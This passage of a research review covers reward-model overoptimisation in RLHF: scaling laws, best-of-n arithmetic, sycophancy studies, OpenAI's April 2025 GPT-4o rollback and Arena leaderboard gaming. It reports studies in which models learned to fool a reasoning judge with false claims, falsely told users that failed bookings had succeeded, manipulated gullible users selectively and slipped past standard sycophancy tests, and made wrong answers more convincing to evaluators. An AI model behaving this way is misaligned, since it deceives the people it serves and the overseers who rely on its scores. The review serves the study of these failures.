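Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, because a model that had moved a given distance had the same gold score with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide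 to what is safe for the other.

### Turning the peak into a number of drafts

The best-of-n gain, αd − βd², has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), half of what the α term alone would give. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak.

The square of d is the KL divergence, which for n drafts equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Unless n is small, the last term is close to 1, so n is roughly exp(d² + 1). Gao and colleagues plot their fitted constants but don't list the values, so the table uses round numbers for illustration. It compares a weaker predictor (β = 1/4) with a stronger one (β = 1/6), with α = 1 for both. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

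| d | KL divergence | Drafts | Gain, weaker predictor | Gain, stronger predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.33 |

With the weaker predictor, the gain peaks at 147 drafts, and choosing from 22,000 is no better than choosing from six. The stronger predictor moves the peak to 22,000 drafts, though the maximum gain is only 50% larger. A modest error in estimating β would therefore make the recommended number of drafts wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. However, a developer who overshoots somewhat does not lose much. With the weaker predictor, going from 147 drafts to 22,000 loses a quarter of the gain, far less than in the earlier example of a judge with corner cases, where the gain collapsed.

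For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are less regular. Gao and colleagues show the answers that one small predictor chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from ten drafts, but a wrong answer about a tornado from a hundred. The predictor scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48.

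### More data and fresh data

The 2022 study could not find a clean rule for how the amount of rating data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each predictor, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. This peak grew linearly with √(log M). For the smallest predictor, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M.

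The peak grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the peak by some amount, the formula implies that raising it by that amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest predictor, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and the statistical test could not distinguish between the formulas with and without the square root. For the larger predictors, the test favoured the square root.

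Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the rule. They assume that quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a system's KL divergence from its starting model is at most K, its average gain cannot exceed σ√(2K), however good its predictor. This explains why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for the curves of 2022. A second limit depends on the data and grows with √(log M), because a predictor can't identify an excellent answer if none of its ratings bear on it. Once the first limit exceeds the second, more searching cannot raise the guaranteed limit and only adds to the risk of exploiting the predictor. Under this theory, K should therefore grow with log M. None of this has been tried with human ratings, and the test of reinforcement learning reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training a model.

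Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes. If they retrain the predictor k times during reinforcement learning, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives an extra gain of βd log k. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues expected to stop holding after some number of rounds. The assumption is generous, since it lets each round repeat the first round's gain, so that ten rounds can reach ten times the original peak. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining on AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark, and found that overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds as the predictors came to match the judge more closely. But the result depended on which model each round started from, and some choices of starting model often failed to undo early overoptimisation.

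### Accurate predictors can still be poor guides

The theorem of Fluri, Lang and colleagues does not show how misleading a predictor's accuracy on a fixed test set is in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten models by corrupting different shares of the training labels. They then treated each model in turn as the judge and the other nine as predictors. The predictors' accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the system of 0.75 after best-of-n and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the predictors perfectly. Accuracy is a useful but unreliable guide to the system's quality, and it is less reliable under reinforcement learning, which moves the model further from its starting point.

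In experiments on creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that the more accurate predictor was usually the worse one for training a language model. Their gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories. They compared predictors that state a verdict immediately with predictors that write out their reasoning first. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning predictors agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But the language models trained with the non-reasoning predictors wrote better in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about two contests in three.

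The reasoning predictors' students also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other predictors' students. One reasoning predictor was a better teacher when half-trained, with 79.2% accuracy, than after further training, with 82.3%. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because the two kinds of predictor were trained differently. The intervals are also wide, and only five of the eight differences are clearly distinct from zero.

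This work agrees with the 2022 study on two points. Larger predictors gave better results, even when they were larger than the language model they trained. The usual constraint on drift from the starting model did not raise quality. When Raychev and colleagues weakened it fifty-fold, the peak score rose from under 400 Elo points to over 1,100. Those runs were short and stayed close to the starting model, so they may have ended before the constraint was needed.

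### A trained model that fooled the gold judge

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed such manipulation in a newer version of the same set-up, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that reasons before giving a score. They fitted predictors of up to 14 billion parameters to its scores and used these predictors to train smaller language models.

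Predictors that scored answers without reasoning produced the familiar pattern, in which the predicted score rises while the gold score eventually falls. Reasoning predictors, which had learned from both the gold model's scores and its written reasoning, seemed to solve this problem. Models trained with them earned very high gold scores on both training questions and new ones.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned a formula for scoring highly without doing what the user asked. The answers contained false claims that led the judge to treat an unhelpful response as correct. The formula worked even though the researchers had seen such answers in early trials and added a rule against them to the gold model's instructions. It also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a trained model with only 8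 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger systems.

A graph of the gold score would have shown this as a success. The failure now lay in the judge rather than between the predictor and the judge, since the predictors were good enough for high predicted scores to bring high gold scores. By copying the judge's reasoning closely, the predictors seem to have copied its weaknesses too, which the small model then found in training. Yudkowsky's argument about predictors that learn people's mistakes would predict this, except that the mistakes here are a machine's. The small model did not need to understand its judge either, because trial and error against the predictor was enough.

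Given this result, a falling gold score in the earlier curves is good evidence that optimisation has gone too far, but a rising one is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. A researcher also has to look at the outputs, or have a different kind of judge do so.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) deliberately put errors into their simulated judges to see whether a chatbot would learn to exploit them. A gold model's errors, by contrast, are accidental. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the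 worst-rated ones. They used the ratings directly, without a separate model to predict them.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation: emotional support, travel and restaurant bookings, advice about risky decisions, and politics. In each, some harmful or dishonest behaviour would please the simulated user. The chatbot found such behaviour within a few rounds in all four, although it explored only through random variation in its replies. For instance, when the booking system failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. The users could not see the error message, so this is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described in theory.

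In a further, more realistic experiment on emotional support, only 2% of users rewarded harmful support, and the chatbot could see notes about each user's character from earlier conversations. It learned to behave harmfully with those users and appropriately with the rest. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two users who send the same message about losing their temper, one described in the notes as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot encouraged the independent user to face the problem and the gullible one to blame other people and behave worse. In related tests without such notes, half the users were easily influenced, and the chatbot could often identify them from small differences in what they wrote.

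Treating the 2% badly and the 98% well earns the highest score, because treating everyone badly would lose the approval of the 98%, and treating everyone well would give up some approval from the 2%. A maximiser that can distinguish between users can therefore raise its score by learning each group's weaknesses separately.

Standard evaluations did not detect the change. On one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training. On a test of toxic language it scored 0.10, compared with 0.12. These tests use general questions, without the signs of vulnerability that triggered the harmful behaviour. An average over all users would also have largely hidden the harm, because the chatbot treated 98% of them well.

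Two attempted remedies had mixed results. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in emotional-support conversations, but it improved the sycophancy score to 0.06, so the chatbot looked safer than the original. They also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

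The researchers also let the chatbot reason privately before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate strategy, but more often it was a distorted justification of whatever training had rewarded. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens rewarded habits without necessarily creating a desire for reward. The distinction may give users little protection, though, because the habits were selective and harmful either way.

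### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model isolates the gap between predictor and judge, but it can't measure the judge's own errors, because the experiment defines the judge as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and their riddle illustrates it. Of 30,000 drafts, the predictor ranked highest an answer about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55 and the right answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so the study counted the pothole answer as the better one.

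The stories in Raychev and colleagues' work had a less obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this, and a person rating them the same way wouldn't notice it either.

A gold model may also be easier to predict than a person. Gold models and predictors often come from the same family of models, as they did in 2022, and may share tendencies that no human rater has. Raychev and colleagues checked part of their ranking with a different judge from the same family. It chose the stories from predictors without reasoning in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to confirm the result. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of their judge's verdicts, and their rule still held fairly well. But unlike a bias that human raters share,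 random noise tends to average out with more data.

The simulated users have the opposite limitation, because Williams and colleagues chose the users' errors themselves. They show that training can find and exploit a judge's errors even when very few judges make them. They considered a trial with real users too costly and, for conversations like these, possibly unethical. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad answers in this way. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can exploit only the mistakes that raters share.

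## Experiments with human judges

Some experiments with real people find that the predictor's estimate differs from the judge's actual verdict, and others find that the judge's hurried verdict differs from a careful one.

### The robot hand and the overworked summaries

The best-known case is the simulated hand that Steiner recalled, from OpenAI's 2017 work, which hovered between the ball and the camera instead of grasping the ball. The two look alike on a flat screen. The predictor was accurate, since people did approve of clips of the hovering hand, but they had judged quickly and wrongly, and a view from the side would have changed their verdict. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They presented the case as an example and did not report how often the hand fooled people, so it shows that this failure can arise by accident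 but not how common it is.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an experiment in which the errors were in the predictor rather than in human judgement. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against the same predictor, let some move much further than others from the starting point, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation. With further optimisation their approval fell, although predicted approval kept rising, and eventually the summaries with higher predicted scores tended to be the ones people liked less. The most heavily optimised summaries still gave the rough gist of the post, but they were long and full of strange phrasing, and readers could easily see that they were bad.

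The gold-model curves of 2022 showed this gap between predictor and judge in more detail. Both early results are now dated, because the systems were far weaker than today's chatbots. In more recent experiments, researchers have looked for outputs that are bad in ways people don't notice.

### Arguments and programs that fooled paid evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers, so it could measure approval and correctness separately.

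The reading and programming tasks both compared evaluators' hurried judgements with the results of much more careful work. In the reading task, each evaluator saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

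Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task they tried two predictors, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a predictor for programming, but evaluators in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

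The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged both versions on 250 questions per task.

| | Reading, predictor for this task | Reading, general predictor | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
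| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. If it had not changed at all, the first two rows would imply that evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs in every hundred. Almost all the extra approval therefore went to wrong outputs. With the predictor made for the reading task, evaluators also approved about five fewer correct answers in every hundred, and their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

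The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes of the reading task for both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, with slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so the result was not driven by a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, because it comes from ten people. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

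Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One argument began by defending the first option and ended by defending the second. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more plausible and sometimes included statistics. A wrong program from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while one from the trained model could pass all the evaluator's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. In one case, an evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the supplied tests, but not the original model's program, which passed 58.3%.

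Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but on these programs it did little better than chance.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on these experiments but came to doubt them, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code for the reading task cut each story off after about 500 tokens. The team had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The predictor received none of the story. The model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the predictor could reward only how good an argument sounded. When the team reran the original training, the model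 answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general predictor. They gave the full story to both the model and the predictor, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

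This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because developers would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong.

Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the cut-off stories. The predicted score rose while accuracy stayed near chance, and they concluded that there was no reward hacking because accuracy did not fall. However, Wen and colleagues had reported much the same pattern, with approval rising and correctness flat. Only human evaluators could have shown whether the new arguments were more convincing. The test also does not show how much of the difference from the original experiment came from the full stories and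 how much from the newer model.

Wen and colleagues told the team that the missing information was deliberate, since people who judge AI outputs often have limited information too. Their own evaluators did have the passage, though, and the paper's main text does not mention that the predictor lacked it. An appendix table omits the passage from the predictor's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, so few readers would have noticed.

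The criticism applies less to the programming task. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Nobody has published a corrected rerun of that task with human evaluators.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the SmartVault, the search favours faking when real protection is difficult. Similarly, a model that cannot see the story can raise its score only by arguing better, while one that can see it can do so more easily by answering correctly. If so, evaluators are most at risk of being misled on questions that the model cannot answer well, and RLHF may do little harm on the rest. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but dispute how often standard training leads them to do so.

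### Agreeable answers and correct ones

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compared answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write 4,096 agreeing answers to each. For each misconception, they kept the agreeing answer that a predictor of human endorsement scored highest.

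The researchers first scored the answers with the predictor that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 chatbot. The predictor rated the answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the predictor's bias towards agreement, because the agreeing answer gave arguments while the correction offered no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the predictor usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

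Sharma and colleagues then asked crowd-workers to choose between the agreeing answers and the corrections with explanations. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet. They also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges were not the users who held the false belief, so the experiment measures whether outsiders who can't look anything up can tell a persuasive falsehood from a persuasive truth, rather than how much people enjoy being agreed with. Their mistakes reflect the gap between unaided and informed judgement, while the predictor's results mix that gap with its own errors.

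When the predictor chose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the chosen answers were more truthful than that model's usual ones. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers it chose were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. In other tests, some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while choosing the best of 32 answers reduced two of the three forms that the researchers measured.

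To find out what people had rewarded, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. Matching the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer people chose. People also rewarded truthfulness. The effect of matching views was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

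This analysis did not separate deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two using the same Anthropic data and two other collections. They used a language model to grade whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In tests, the grader matched people's labels about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

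| | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore a preference for agreeing with people who were right. But voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with bad moral and interpersonal claims, while the Community Alignment annotators, who came from five countries, slightly disfavoured it. The collections differ in their questions, instructions and judges, so we can't tell which of these matters most. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that people in general reward flattery.

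A weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.2 in predicted score. Under the exponential tilting described earlier, with λ at 0.1, a model that agreed half the time before RLHF would agree 88% of the time afterwards. This need not do harm if the predictor has learned to score agreement higher only where it is deserved. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on data full of valid claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

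### Training a system against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to reproducing the predict-then-maximise design in a laboratory. They recorded people's choices in simple games and trained a small neural network to predict those choices. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a target, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

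In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face as a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. Its goal was to make people favour a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it. It assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player missed most of them.

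The same adversary achieved 76.4% against the network it had trained on. That is 26.4 points above an even split, compared with 20 points for people, so about three-quarters of the effect transferred to people. The remaining 6.4 points are a gap between the network's predictions and people's choices, though this may partly reflect differences between the people who supplied the data and those who took the test. The 20 points reflect a weakness in how people themselves choose. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1% against the network fitted to people, which suggests that exploiting people well required a model of people.

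The effects in the other games were smaller or less direct. In a test of attention, volunteers had to press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. The 139 volunteers who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In a game of trust, a volunteer could send money to the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled whatever the volunteer sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary that aimed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues gave another adversary the goal of a fair outcome, and it narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

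These experiments show that a system can find real human weaknesses by searching against an imperfect model of people. They do not measure endorsement, since nobody rated an output. The adversary also controlled the rewards, and the volunteers had little opportunity to reflect or seek advice. *Attractor Inversion* (2026) has since examined adversaries in two of the same kinds of game, using simpler models of choice that are easier to inspect. According to its analysis, adversaries gradually change the tendencies that people's choices return to, rather than swaying people one decision at a time.

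### How far current systems can move people

Yudkowsky argued that people can resist only about as much manipulation as other people can produce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with some of the best human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

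Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems shifted people's views by about 14 points, ordinary crowd-workers by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They did not significantly improve even after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

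The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI systems in this experiment were moderately more persuasive than the best people, which supports Yudkowsky's prediction that a machine could out-persuade people, but nothing in the results resembles "breaking" the listener.

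The advantage also held in the last experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Persuading people doesn't necessarily mean misleading them. Someone who changes their mind may be correcting a mistake, and giving to a children's charity is not a mistake at all. The policy proposals had no agreed right answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure what people would have concluded after studying the subject for themselves, so the 14 points can't be divided into learning and being misled. The AI systems also had instructions to persuade, and nobody had trained them on these people's ratings. The experiment therefore measures how far people can be persuaded, but it doesn't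 show what would happen if an AI searched for whatever won their approval.

The evidence on accuracy comes closer to measuring errors in judgement. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy, so these are correlations across conversations. But if people react to true and false claims in much the same way, a predictor fitted to their reactions would be unlikely to score the false ones lower. An AI that maximised the predictor's score would tend to add more claims, whether or not they were true.

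Most of the effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. So a rating given straight after a conversation is a poor guide to what the same person will think months later. The later view is not necessarily more considered, though, because people can forget good arguments as easily as bad ones.

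## Observations of deployed systems

Unlike paid evaluators, chatbot users judge answers to their own questions, and some of them act on those answers. Companies have used these users' judgements to train models, decide which version to release and rank competing products. The resulting evidence comes from real use with real stakes, but companies usually change several things at once and choose what to publish.

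### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

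OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

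A small change in the weights given to reward signals can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60, and training starts to favour flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not disclose its weights.

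OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

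Users' approval influenced the update twice, as a reward during training and as a reason to release the result. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against errors in the thumbs signal because both depended on whether people liked the answers soon after reading them. The testers had only a vague impression, but they were judging by a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

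OpenAI thinks that the thumbs signal probably amplified the problem. This is plausible, but neither account compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without that signal, and other changes could have contributed. OpenAI also deliberately adjusted the model's default personality in the update, which may have made it too warm regardless of the thumbs signal. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear why users liked the update in the A/B test but concerns arose within days of the full release. People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it, which would be a gap between quick and considered judgement. Or the small test group may have missed the kinds of users or conversations in which the model behaved worst.

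OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. The two accounts contain no results from these plans. Anthropic, a competitor, reported in 2026 that sycophancy had declined across generations of its own models but had not disappeared.

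OpenAI noticed this failure within three days because the behaviour was conspicuous. A subtler fault that users kept liking would have passed the same tests and might have stayed in the product much longer.

### Leaderboards built from votes

Public votes also influence which models developers release. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote between two models whose names are hidden. The site converts the votes into a score for each model with the same formula that developers use to fit a predictor. Near the end of development, a company often has several versions of a model that perform about equally well overall. If it submits them all and releases the one with the highest score, it is using public votes to do best-of-n selection on whole models instead of single answers.

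Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The site did not require developers to release every version they tested or to reveal the scores of those they dropped.

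Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard in early April 2025. According to a news report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they thought some lower-ranked models were better. This was probably because the version Meta entered, which was "optimized for conversationality", differed slightly from the one it gave to users. Voters and users were judging different models, so the users' disappointment is not evidence that voters overrated the model they saw. Meta's choice of version does suggest that it expected a more conversational style to win votes.

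Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, gives an example of that style. When asked the time, the leaderboard version replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of simply answering. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The company concludes that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct.

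This is weak evidence, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable. The figure is also surprisingly high, since a voter who tossed a coin would disagree with Surge AI only half the time if every vote had a clear winner. Random carelessness would distort a ranking much less than a preference that most voters share, such as a liking for bold text. An analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues provides firmer evidence of a shared preference, because it found that Arena voters strongly favoured answers that agreed with bad moral claims.

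Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena, the leaderboard's operator, about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. They estimated the gain with a simulation but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Arena replied that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers chose this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

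The researchers also tested this in practice by secretly submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who submitted 27 identical copies and reported only the highest score could expect luck in the voting to make that score about 20 points too high, which is an instance of the optimizer's curse.

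New votes do remove this kind of luck, as Arena says. It also claims that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That follows only if votes measure quality. A version that wins because people like its emojis will keep winning with new voters, who will probably like them too. In another test by Singh and colleagues, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. More votes could show whether voters really prefer the second version, but not whether it gives better answers.

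Arena first replied publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, which stops companies from simply reporting their highest test result. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on software and AI, objected that this misses the main problem, which is that a company can still test dozens of models, release whichever scores highest and keep the other scores hidden. He said this rewards companies for gaming the scores.

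Developers can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, but varied the share that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
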